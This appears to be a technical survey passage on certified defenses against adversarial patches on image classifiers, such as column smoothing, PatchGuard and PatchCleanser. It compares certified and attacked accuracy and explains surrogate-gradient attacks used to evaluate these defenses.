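| ImageNet, 42×42 | 25 | 0.2 | 66 of 299 | 132 | 44.6% | 13.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the voting defense's certified accuracy is 27 percentage points higher than that of the best model Chiang and colleagues trained with interval bounds, and its clean accuracy is 36 points higher. Training took about 2.5 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth as long as for their model. On MNIST, interval bounds certified more images, 60.4% against 52.4%.

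The ImageNet result was the first patch certificate reported at that scale. The certified accuracy is low, but a stronger attack can't lower it, and it is about equal to the 14% accuracy that LGS kept under the adapted attack with patches of the same size. But LGS is far more accurate on clean images.

The width of the bands involves a trade-off. A wider band shows the network more of the object, but a patch also touches more bands. These are validation results for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, with $\theta = 0.3$:

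| $s$ | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Even bands one pixel wide give 72.6% clean accuracy. At $s = 11$, certifying an image requires the winning class to lead by 30 out of 32 possible votes, and 45.1% of images still meet this requirement. At $s = 13$ the required lead would be 34, which is more than the number of votes, so the method couldn't certify anything.

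Block smoothing did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, with a best certified accuracy of 56.1% on the validation images, and clearly worse on MNIST, with 44.0%. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Levine and Feizi suggested that a column shows the network more varied parts of the image than a block does. Block smoothing is also slow, because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 blocks.

Later work showed that much of the weakness on ImageNet came from the base classifier. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept the voting rule but used a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of small tiles and can leave out the blank ones. Against patches covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy rose to 38.3% and clean accuracy to 69.3%. They also got 18.3% certified accuracy from the older type of network, partly by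 stopping training at a better point.

Voting no longer gives the best results on ImageNet. *MRCert* reports 71.4% clean accuracy for a recent voting defense and 41.2% certified accuracy against 32×32 patches in 224×224 images. PatchCURE, which masks parts of the image and checks whether the predictions agree, has 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy in the same comparison.

### Exact counts and sampled counts

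The "(De)Randomized" in the title of Levine and Feizi's paper refers to randomized smoothing, an older method that classifies many random variations of an image and takes a vote. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adds random noise to every pixel. There are too many possible noise patterns to try them all, so the method estimates each class's share of the vote from a sample.

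An earlier defense by Levine and Feizi had the same problem. It showed the network a random selection of individual pixels, for example 45 of the 784 in an MNIST digit, and there are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose those 45.

A certificate based on a sample can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the allowed probability of wrongly claiming robustness, the probability of missing a robust image and the number of samples. Levine and Feizi used 95% confidence in their sampling experiments, so an image that didn't qualify for a certificate had up to a 5% chance of receiving one. Column smoothing has no such error because the program counts the votes of all 32 bands.

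Exact counting also certifies more images than random sampling. Levine and Feizi ran column smoothing with randomly sampled bands, using 1,000 samples to pick the leading class and 10,000 to estimate its share. The sampled version's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.4%, compared with 57.4% for exact counting without the threshold.

Sampling error explains only part of this difference. The sampling method estimates only the winner's share and assumes that all other votes could belong to a single rival. If a patch touches a share $\Delta$ of the bands, the winner therefore needs more than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of the votes. Levine and Feizi count the votes exactly, so the winner needs only a lead of more than $2\Delta$ over each rival. In the CIFAR-10 example, $\Delta$ is one quarter. Suppose an image gets 20 votes for cat and three for each of four other classes. An exact certificate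 needs a lead of more than 16 votes, and cat leads by 17. The sampling method requires more than 24 votes for cat, so it could not certify this image even with unlimited samples.

### Why the gradient is zero

Let $F_c$ be a band's softmax score for class $c$, and $v_c$ its vote:

$$v_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_c \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } F_c < \theta. \end{cases}$$

Suppose that $\theta = 0.3$ and the band gives the true class a score of 0.62. An attacker who lowers the score to 0.50, then 0.40, then 0.31 is making progress, but the vote stays at 1 throughout. At 0.29 it drops to 0, and lowering the score further has no effect. The slope of the vote with respect to the score is therefore zero everywhere except at exactly 0.3, where it doesn't exist. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a pixel value $x_i$ is

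$$\frac{\partial v_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{d v_c}{d F_c}\cdot\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i} = 0 \cdot \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial x_i} = 0 .$$

The vote counts are sums of such votes, so their gradients are also zero, as are those of any loss computed from the counts. Voting for the highest-scoring class instead of using a threshold has the same problem, because that vote also changes in jumps.

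If an evaluator ran Patch-IFGSM directly on the vote counts, all 150 steps of a restart would therefore leave the patch as the random noise it started with. The attack would only paste 80 squares of noise onto the image. Accuracy would probably stay close to the clean 83.8%, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing about how the classifier holds up against an optimized patch.

Athalye and colleagues left defenses with proofs out of their study of misleading gradients. The counting proof here doesn't use gradients, so their absence can't inflate certified accuracy, though it can inflate accuracy under attack. About 26% of the CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly but have no certificate, and a gradient attack that gets no gradient could make nearly all of them look robust.

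### A side effect of counting

The protection comes from limiting how many bands a patch can touch and how much each band can contribute. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) showed why an ordinary network lacks both limits. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, each local feature depends on a region of 483×483 pixels, so even a small patch can affect most of the features. The network then averages the features, so a few very large values can decide the result.

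Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so they limit what each band can contribute, just as hard votes do. A classifier could therefore add up the scores instead of counting votes. A patch could still change each class's total by at most $m+s-1$, so a lead of more than $2(m+s-1)$ would still guarantee the prediction. This classifier would have usable gradients and a certificate of the same kind.

Metzen and Yatsura tried something similar with their defense BagCert, which computes the votes for all regions in a single pass. They wanted gradients because they train the network on the result of the vote. Their standard version uses hard votes and substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass, much as BPDA does. When they used softmax scores throughout, training was reliable but accuracy was lower. With the sigmoid instead of softmax, four of five training runs collapsed to chance level. They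 kept the hard votes because these trained well without further tuning.

Attacks that don't use the classifier's gradient can still work. A reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper pointed out that the threshold made a direct gradient attack infeasible and asked for a test without gradients. Levine and Feizi responded with an experiment on aerial photographs, using patches that were made independently of the classifier under attack and covered up to a quarter of the image. Accuracy fell from 80% to 66% with column smoothing and from 93% to 23% without a defense. The defense helped considerably, but some patches still caused errors.

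An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier can do better than this, because the softmax scores before the thresholding step still have useful gradients. Levine and Feizi's surrogate attack uses these gradients.

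## Attacking counted votes through a softmax surrogate

Levine and Feizi attacked their own classifier using a surrogate, a similar classifier whose output changes smoothly with the pixels. The surrogate supplies the gradients, but a patch counts as a success only if it makes the real vote-counting classifier misclassify the image.

### From votes to average scores

Column smoothing compares each band's softmax scores with the threshold $\theta$ to get votes. The surrogate skips this comparison and averages the scores themselves over all $w$ bands. If band $b$ of the patched image $x'$ gives class $k$ the score $F_k(x',b)$, the average for that class is

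$$G_k(x') = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{b=1}^{w} F_k(x',b).$$

The attack raises the loss $-\ln G_y(x')$, where $y$ is the true class. Its gradient with respect to the patch values $p$ is

$$\nabla_p\big(-\ln G_y\big) = -\,\frac{\sum_b \nabla_p F_y(x',b)}{\sum_b F_y(x',b)} .$$

Patch-IFGSM uses only the gradient's signs, which the denominator doesn't affect because it is always positive. Each step therefore moves every patch value in the direction that lowers the sum of the true class's scores. With bands four pixels wide, every pixel lies in four bands. Suppose raising a pixel value changes the true class's score in those bands at rates of −0.30, +0.05, +0.10 and −0.02. The sum is −0.17, so the attack raises the value, even though this increases the true class's score in two of the four bands.

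With the settings that Levine and Feizi used on CIFAR-10, the attack runs roughly as follows:

```
repeat 80 times:
    place a 5×5 square of random pixels at a random location
    repeat 150 times:
        compute the gradient of −ln(average score of y)
        move each patch value by 0.05 in the direction of its sign
        clip the patch to [0, 1]
        count the real votes on the new image
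        if the winner is not y: save the image as a success
```

Counting the votes adds almost no cost, because the next gradient step needs the same softmax scores.

### Why a recorded success is genuine

The surrogate and the real classifier can predict different classes, even on an image without a patch. Suppose the true class is cat, and cat has a lower class number than dog. In 24 bands, cat scores 0.35 and dog 0.29. In the other eight, cat scores 0.05 and dog 0.90. With $\theta = 0.3$, cat wins by 24 votes to 8, which is just enough for a certificate against 5×5 patches. But the average scores are 0.28 for cat and 0.44 for dog, so the surrogate predicts dog. An evaluator who judged success by the surrogate would wrongly report that the certificate was broken.

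Checking the real vote prevents this mistake. Every success is a specific image in the threat set that the deployed classifier gets wrong, and anyone can confirm it by running the classifier once. A poor surrogate can make the attack miss damaging patches, but it can't produce a false success. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, however poor the surrogate is.

The check has to match the deployed classifier exactly, including its rule for ties. A 16–16 tie is an error only if the rival has the lower class number. An evaluator who wants to save the attacked image as an ordinary file should also round the patch to 256 levels per color and recount the votes, because rounding could lift a band's score just over the threshold and restore a vote.

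### The experiment on CIFAR-10

The version Levine and Feizi submitted to NeurIPS had no such attack. The reviewer who suggested a test without gradients wanted a tighter upper bound on true robustness, which could otherwise be anywhere between the certified and the clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi added the surrogate attack in the published paper, where they call it "necessary due diligence".

They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with the defense set to bands four pixels wide and $\theta = 0.3$, the settings with the best certified accuracy. For comparison, they attacked an undefended ResNet-18, a common type of image network. The defense classifies bands with a modified ResNet-18, so the two classifiers are similar in size.

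Levine and Feizi show the accuracies under attack in a graph but don't state the numbers. They report that the certified lower bounds held and that column smoothing was significantly more robust than the undefended network.

The comparison favors column smoothing somewhat, because the attack on it used a surrogate's gradients, while the attack on the undefended network used that network's own. But a weak surrogate can't explain most of the difference if the undefended ResNet-18 is about as fragile as the networks that Chiang and colleagues attacked. Those networks kept only 0.4% accuracy against 5×5 patches, while column smoothing's certificates guarantee 57.6% on the CIFAR-10 test set against any such patch.

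The surrogate's quality matters only for images that the classifier gets right but can't certify, which are about 26% of images, or about 131 in a sample of 500.

### An earlier attack on smoothed classifiers

Levine and Feizi describe their surrogate as similar to an attack by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. That attack was designed for randomized smoothing with noise added to every pixel, where the result of the vote also changes in jumps. Salman and colleagues therefore replaced each predicted class with softmax scores, averaged the scores over the noise and increased $-\ln$ of the true class's average.

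The attack has to average the scores before taking the logarithm. An earlier paper on this kind of classifier, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, suggested taking the logarithm for each noisy copy and then averaging, but found such attacks ineffective. To see why the order matters, suppose the true class scores 0.50 on one band and 0.001 on another, and the attacker can make one of two changes.

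| Change | Rise in $-\ln$ of the average | Rise in the average of $-\ln$ | Votes lost at $\theta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0 |

With the average of logarithms, the useless change looks more than three times as good as the useful one. The slope of $-\ln F$ is $-1/F$, so the bands with the lowest scores dominate the gradient, even though the true class has already lost their votes. With the logarithm of the average, every band's score has the same weight. In Salman and colleagues' terms, averaging the logarithms means looking for an image that fools the base network despite the noise, while taking the logarithm of the average attacks the smoothed classifier itself.

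Salman and colleagues had to estimate the average from a sample of noise patterns and found little benefit in using more than 128. Column smoothing has only 32 bands on CIFAR-10, so Levine and Feizi could compute the average exactly.

Salman and colleagues also trained networks on the images their attack produced. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% for whole-image changes with a Euclidean length up to 0.5. Training on attacks against the base network alone gave noticeably worse certificates. These results are good evidence that the surrogate's gradients are informative, because a weak attack can't inflate certified accuracy.

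### Where scores and votes disagree

Even with the logarithm in the right place, a lower average score doesn't always mean fewer votes. If one band's score for the true class falls from 0.95 to 0.35, the sum of scores in the surrogate drops by 0.60, but the true class keeps that band's vote. If another band's score falls from 0.32 to 0.28, the true class loses a vote, but the sum drops by only 0.04, one fifteenth as much.

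This matters when brightening a pixel lowers the score in the first band but raises it in the second, because the attack may brighten the pixel and miss the vote it could have won. If the bands don't conflict, the attack can lower both scores.

The surrogate's loss also depends only on the true class, whereas the real classifier compares that class with the others. In the earlier example with 22 votes for cat and 8 for dog, a patch that removes a cat vote in all eight bands it touches still leaves cat ahead by 14 to 8, so to succeed it must also add votes for dog. Lowering cat's score raises the scores of other classes and tends to favor whichever class is already strong in that band. But that class could be dog in one band and deer in the next, and if no other class reaches 0.3, the band abstains.

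Such images are probably common. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that column smoothing on CIFAR-10 has 83.9% clean accuracy, 68.9% certified accuracy against 2×2 patches (0.4% of the image) and 56.2% against 5×5 patches (2.4%). If the bands were four pixels wide, as the figures suggest, a certificate required a lead of about 10 votes for the smaller patch and 16 for the larger one. About 13% of all images would then be correctly classified with a lead of 10 to 15 votes, and another 15% with a smaller lead. Removing votes from the true class therefore can't be enough on nearly half of the images that a 5×5 patch might break.

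Very confident bands cause a further problem. When the true class's logit changes, its softmax score changes at the rate $F_y(1-F_y)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.001 at a score of 0.999. Using signs keeps the step size constant even when all slopes are tiny. But the attack adds up the slopes before taking the sign, so when a pixel lies in both confident and uncertain bands, the uncertain ones determine the direction, even if the attack also needs votes from the confident ones.

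### Making the attack cheaper

With 80 restarts of 150 steps, the attack runs the network on 32 × 12,000 = 384,000 bands per image. Three quarters of these passes are unnecessary because a 5×5 patch leaves 24 of the 32 bands untouched, so their scores don't change and they contribute nothing to the gradient's numerator. An evaluator can count their votes once and run only the other eight bands at every step. Apart from rounding, the attack then takes the same steps and finds the same successes with about 96,000 band passes. With the original amount of compute, it could use 320 restarts instead of 80.

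The original votes also show where no patch can work. Let $T$ be the set of bands that a patch at a given position touches, and let $v_k(b)$ be 1 if band $b$ originally votes for class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The most that a patch there can reduce the true class's lead over class $k$ is

$$\sum_{b \in T}\big(v_y(b) + 1 - v_k(b)\big).$$

In the image with 22 cat votes and 8 dog votes, dog needs to make up 15 votes. Suppose that at some position, seven of the touched bands vote only for cat and one votes only for dog. The sum is then 14, so no patch at that position can make dog win. If the same is true for every other rival, the attacker can skip the position. An attacker can avoid wasted restarts by using the same position-by-position counts that help Metzen and Yatsura certify more images.

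### Making the attack stronger

The simplest way to deal with rival classes is to choose one, $k$, and raise $G_k - G_y$ instead of $-\ln G_y$. The steps then push the bands that the patch touches toward the same wrong class. The runner-up is the natural first choice, but a class with fewer votes may be easier to promote there. With ten classes, it is practical to try every rival that could still win.

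The surrogate could also imitate the threshold more closely by replacing each score $F$ with a smooth vote,

$$\tilde v = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(F-\theta)/\tau}} .$$

This is close to 0 well below the threshold and close to 1 well above it. The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply it rises in between. The table shows how much the two changes from the earlier example reduce a raw score and a smooth vote.

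| Change in one band | Drop in raw score | Drop in smooth vote, $\tau = 0.2$ | Drop in smooth vote, $\tau = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.35, no vote lost | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.32 to 0.28, one vote lost | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

With $\tau = 0.02$, the change that removes a vote counts for more, as it should. But the curve is then so flat at a score of 0.95 that confident bands would again have almost no gradient. A reasonable compromise is to begin each restart with a large $\tau$, so that every band contributes some gradient, and reduce it as the scores approach the threshold.

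The loss can instead leave a small margin below the threshold and ignore any further drop. If it uses $\max(F_y, 0.25)$ in place of $F_y$, the attack gains nothing by pushing a lost band from 0.25 to zero and can concentrate on bands that still vote for the true class. The margin also keeps rounding from undoing a success. However, a drop from 0.95 to 0.35 still counts as 0.60, so this change doesn't solve that problem.

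An attacker can also work on the votes directly, without gradients. Salman and colleagues describe an estimate of the gradient that multiplies each random noise pattern $\delta$ by the resulting score and averages the products:

$$\nabla G_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\!\left[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,F_y(x+\delta)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Patterns that produce high scores get more weight, so the average points toward higher scores. The formula works even if $F_y$ is a vote that is always 0 or 1. In their tests the attack was nevertheless quite weak, and they suspected that the estimates were too noisy.

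An attacker could use the same method against column smoothing by adding noise to the patch and estimating how the vote lead responds, even though column smoothing itself adds no noise to the pixels. With 100 noise patterns per step and eight bands per pattern, each step would take 800 band passes. A budget of 384,000 passes would cover only 480 steps, or about three restarts.

Random search, which Croce and colleagues used for patches, makes better use of the budget. The search would use the real vote lead to choose which changes to keep. The same 384,000 passes are enough for 48,000 proposals. Most small changes won't alter any votes, so the search could break ties using the average scores. It could also start from the patch that left the smallest lead in the gradient attack, but that attack would then need to save its near misses as well as its successes.

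Levine and Feizi report results only for the plain softmax surrogate, so it is unclear how much these changes would lower attacked accuracy. In the closest tests, Salman and colleagues tried their gradient-free estimate on other classifiers, which add noise, and Metzen and Yatsura used a smooth substitute for hard votes to train a defense rather than to attack one.

### Surrogates for masking defenses

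Surrogates are also useful against defenses that cover parts of the image and compare the resulting predictions. Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser does this with an ordinary image classifier and usually 36 masks. For 32×32 patches on 224×224 images, each mask is a 64×64 square. The masks overlap so that at least one always hides the whole patch.

PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 predictions agree, it returns that class. Otherwise, for each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one, it adds every mask in turn as a second mask and classifies the image again. If all 36 two-mask predictions match the first mask's original prediction, PatchCleanser returns that class. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common prediction from the first round.

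An image gets a certificate if the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, the strongest version of the defense has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy.

Xiang and colleagues see no need to test any particular attack, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against all attacks in the threat set. They also note in their code's documentation that the code contains no attack. Their argument is correct for the lower bound, but without an attack the only upper bound is clean accuracy, as the NeurIPS reviewer pointed out about column smoothing. For the ImageNet model, the two bounds are almost 22 percentage points apart.

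PatchCleanser compares predicted classes, so its final answer has no useful gradient either, but the proof shows where to look for a successful patch. One can exist only if some pair of masks, A and B, causes an error on the image without a patch. Suppose the attacker places the patch where mask A hides it completely and finds pixel values that produce the same wrong class under the other 35 masks. Mask A alone still gives the right class, so PatchCleanser tests it in the second round. Adding mask B causes an error, so mask A fails the test and PatchCleanser returns the wrong class from the first round.

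An evaluator could therefore use the average softmax score of a chosen wrong class over those 35 masked images as a surrogate. The attack would raise this average with signed steps and regularly run the full PatchCleanser procedure to check whether it had actually succeeded. This is probably harder than attacking an undefended network, because the masks next to A can hide part of the patch, and the rest must still fool the network.

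*PatchZero* (Xu, 2023) describes an attack on a masking defense that has no certificate. A detector marks each pixel as patch or not, and the defense blanks out the marked pixels before classification. The marks are binary, so Xu used BPDA to get a gradient through them. Xu also trained the detector on patches from this attack and reports that it learned to detect them effectively. But without a certificate, this result depends on how good the BPDA approximation was.

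Zheng and colleagues compared defenses for object detectors and found that some were hard to attack because the gradient search was difficult. One of them, PAD, uses a complex model that divides an image into objects. Another, DIFFender, uses a diffusion model, whose randomness makes it harder to train a patch. Column smoothing has neither obstacle, since its 32 bands are fixed and the surrogate's gradient is exact. An attack on it can still fail because the average scores predict the votes poorly, or because the attack tries too few positions and starting patches.

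## The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

When an attack fails on an image that has no certificate, the image may be robust even though the proof is too coarse to show it. Or a damaging patch may exist that the attack missed. Let $v$, $r$ and $a$ now stand for certified, true robust and attacked accuracy over a whole test set. The gap is then

$$a - v \;=\; (r - v) + (a - r),$$

where $r - v$ is the share of robust images without a certificate, and $a - r$ is the share of vulnerable images that the attack didn't break.

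Certificates nearly always miss some robust images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes them as sound but incomplete, meaning that every certified image is robust but some robust images get no certificate.

Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on traffic signs, using a small network trained in the ordinary way. The defense certified 1.7% of the images, and accuracy under attack was 72.8%. A strict proof and a weak attack could both explain this 71-point gap. The proof requires a correct answer under every pair of masks, but a single mask can hide the digits of a speed limit, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs got a certificate. The attack ran for 100 steps at one random position and targeted the undefended network. True robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two figures. Training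 on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5%, but that result is for a different classifier and doesn't show how many signs the first one would have classified correctly under every patch.

An evaluator can learn more about a given classifier by tightening its certificate, which may show that more images were already robust, or by strengthening the attack, which may show that more were vulnerable. Images that are neither certified nor successfully attacked remain undecided. Exact verification would settle them, because it searches the whole threat set until it finds a damaging patch or proves that none exists.

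The solver that Gowal and colleagues compared with interval bounds is close to exact for whole-image changes. For column smoothing, an exact method would have to work out which combinations of votes a patch can produce in eight bands at once, for every patch position and every rival class. Each vote is the output of an entire ResNet-18, so this would take far more computation than counting votes.

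### Counting votes by position

Tightening the certificate for column smoothing takes almost no extra computation. Levine and Feizi's theorem covers the case where every band the patch touches voted for the winner before the attack and votes only for the rival afterwards. In many images this can't happen, because some of those bands didn't vote for the winner before the attack.

Suppose the 32 bands of a CIFAR-10 image vote in a repeating pattern of five for cat, two for dog and one abstention. Cat leads 20 votes to 8. The bands are four pixels wide, so a 5×5 patch touches eight neighboring bands, and the theorem requires a lead of 16. Cat's lead is only 12, so the image gets no certificate.

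Because the pattern repeats every eight bands, any eight neighboring bands contain exactly five votes for cat and two for dog. The attacker can remove only those five cat votes and add dog votes only in the six bands that had none.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 20 | 8 |
| Worst case in the simple theorem | 12 | 16 |
| Votes in the 24 untouched bands | 15 | 6 |
| Worst case, counted by position | 15 | 14 |

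Wherever the patch goes, cat keeps at least 15 votes, dog gets at most 14, and no other class can get more than eight. So no 5×5 patch attack on this image can succeed.

Certification uses the same calculation that lets an attacker skip patch positions where the attack cannot succeed. If the attacker could skip every position for every rival class, the image is certified. A program has to check only 28 horizontal positions, using votes it already has.

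The arrangement of the votes matters as well as the totals. If cat still led 20 to 8 but eight neighboring bands all voted for cat, a patch over those bands might change the result to 12 to 16. Counting votes by position wouldn't certify that image either.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang et al.) makes this argument with a smaller example, in which the correct class leads by eight votes to three and the attacker can change three neighboring votes. Its defense also changes how the classifier counts. For each class, it finds the group of neighboring bands with the most evidence for that class, deletes that evidence and adds up the rest. The group is as wide as the set of bands a patch can touch.

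A patch then can't raise a class above the total that class has outside the patch. If the patch creates more evidence than any other group has, the defense deletes the patch's evidence. Otherwise, it deletes another group with at least as much. In the example with 32 bands, dog would end with at most six votes. Cat would have 15 votes outside the patch, and the defense would delete at most five of those, so cat would win by at least 10 to 6.

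The gains over Levine and Feizi's classifier were modest. For patches covering 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, Xiang and colleagues report 57.7% certified accuracy, compared with 56.2% for column smoothing. On ImageNet, with 2% patches, the figures were 15.7% and 14.0%. These gains come partly from the new counting rule and from using softmax scores instead of hard votes, which gave 56.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

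Another result in the same paper shows the effect of a better proof alone. Xiang and colleagues set up a classifier for patches covering up to 3% of the image and tested it on ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. The basic proof certified 83.0% of the images. A sharper proof, which used the fact that the actual patch covered only 1% of the image, certified 87.1% against such patches. The classifier was the same in both cases, so at least 4.1% of the images were robust to 1% patches but not certified by the basic proof.

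Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert, which also counts by position, reached about 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. Column smoothing reached 57.6% and 83.8%. BagCert also uses a different network and training method, so counting by position probably explains only part of the difference.

### Sampling error

A small gap may also be partly due to chance. If a classifier gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly

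$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Chiang and colleagues measured 29.1% accuracy under attack on 400 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.5 points. They reported a gap of 4.2 points between attacked and certified accuracy. With a different sample, they might have found almost no gap or one twice as large. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take nearly 8,000 images.

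A better approach is to compute certificates for the same 400 images that the attack tries. A sample with unusually many easy images then raises both figures, and much of the error cancels out. The results might look like this:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 100 images | 0 images |
| No certificate | 17 images | 283 images |

Certified accuracy is 25% and attacked accuracy is 29.25%, much like the published figures. The upper right cell must be zero if the certificates are valid, so the gap is exactly the 17 images in the lower left cell for this set of 400. For new images, the estimated gap is 4.25 points, with an interval of about ±2 points. That is less than half the uncertainty of comparing different samples, and it requires no extra attacks.

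The paired table also identifies the undecided images, so the evaluator can concentrate on them. In Levine and Feizi's experiment, about 131 of the 500 images were probably correct but uncertified. Only these images can change the size of the gap. Spending the whole budget on them would allow about 305 restarts per image instead of 80. (Attacks on certified images are still useful for finding mistakes in the proof or the code.)

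Pairing also helps when comparing two defenses. Suppose defense A gets 81% of 500 attacked images right and defense B gets 78%. If each defense had its own sample, the interval around the three-point difference would be about ±5 points. On a shared sample, only the images on which the defenses disagree affect the difference. If A alone is right on 25 images and B alone on 10, the interval shrinks to about ±2.3 points. It no longer includes zero, so A is probably better against this attack.

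Saxena and colleagues used the same 2,000 images and the same patch locations for every method, which makes this kind of comparison possible. But they report only totals, so readers can't see which images account for the differences.

### Attacks on later certified defenses

After 2020, the main papers on certified patch defenses mostly reported clean and certified accuracy. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues attacked only undefended networks, with 500 gradient steps at each of five random positions, and evaluated their defended classifiers only by proof. The main results for BagCert, smoothed vision transformers and PatchCleanser are also clean and certified accuracies. *CertMask* mentions shared attack settings for all the defenses it compares but gives no accuracy under attack.

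Recently, Zhou and colleagues used Patch-IFGSM to test HiCert, a defense that detects patches, and *MRCert* used it to test two defenses meant to recover the correct class. Both papers copied Levine and Feizi's attack settings and used 500 images per dataset. In both, the attack took its gradients from the undefended base network and ignored the masks that the defense adds. The papers' stated reason is to compare defenses fairly. An attack designed for the full defense would probably succeed more often.

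The two recovery defenses in *MRCert*, PatchCURE and MRCert itself, both use masking and share the same base network. All images are 224×224 pixels, including those from CIFAR-10, which the researchers enlarged.

| Dataset, patch | Defense | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16×16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 67.6% | 63.5% | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, 16×16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 62.4% | 57.8% | 4.6 |
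| ImageNet, 32×32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | PatchCURE | 98.2% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | MRCert | 97.6% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 15.0 |

The attacked accuracies come from 500 images, while the clean and certified accuracies come from the full test sets. Each ImageNet gap is therefore uncertain by about four percentage points, and the gaps for 16×16 patches could be close to zero.

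Although the attack ignored the defenses, it was surprisingly effective on ImageNet. With 32×32 patches, PatchCURE classifies 28% of the images correctly without being able to certify them. The attack lowered accuracy by 19 points, so roughly two thirds of these images are vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered PatchCURE's accuracy by only 7 of a possible 17 points. The remaining uncertified images may be robust, or they may be vulnerable only to an attack that takes the masks into account.

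The attack on these two defenses also kept only the highest-loss patch for each image, so it may have discarded others that would have fooled the defense. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by running their detectors after every step. They counted an image as broken if any misclassified version triggered no warning.

Their simplest detector classifies an image under 36 masks and gives a warning if any prediction differs from the unmasked one. The proof requires the network to give the correct class under all 36 masks. If a patch then causes an error, at least one mask hides the patch and restores the correct class, so the predictions disagree.

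For 32×32 patches on ImageNet, this detector certified 69.3% of the images, and the attack evaded it on more than a quarter. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy was therefore less than about six points, before allowing for sampling error. Most of the images that the detector could not certify were vulnerable to the attack.

The same detector had a larger gap on traffic signs. It certified 74.3% of them against 32×32 patches, the smallest size, and the attack evaded it on 6.8% to 18.8%, depending on patch size. The gap for the smallest patch was therefore between about 7 and 19 points. Zhou and colleagues found that the gaps generally shrank as patches got smaller.

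A gap can be large because the attack was weak. Saxena and colleagues report 85.7% attacked and 60.0% certified accuracy for PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 trained on masked signs, a gap of almost 26 points. They used the same weak attack as on the small network. The gap is much larger than those in the Patch-IFGSM tests on ImageNet, but the datasets, defenses and attacks all differ. Without a stronger attack on the same signs, a reader can't tell whether PatchCleanser's proof is especially loose on them.

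### Where certified accuracy stands

The usual benchmark on ImageNet is a square patch covering about 2% of the image, or 32×32 pixels in a 224×224 image. The defenses in the table return a class for every image and cannot raise an alarm instead. ViP is a voting defense that uses a vision transformer. Greedy Cutout is a method that trains PatchCleanser's network on partly covered images.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
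|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| ViP | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The results come from different papers and networks, so small differences in the table mean little, but the overall progress is large. In 2020 column smoothing could certify about one image in seven, and the best PatchCleanser version now certifies almost two in three. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images.

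CertMask has the highest figure, but its published proof doesn't show that its voting rule returns the right class. The defense classifies the image under a set of masks arranged so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If all predictions agree, it returns that class. Otherwise it looks for a class with exactly six predictions, and if there is none, it returns the most common class. The theorems in *CertMask* establish only how many masks are needed to cover every patch position.

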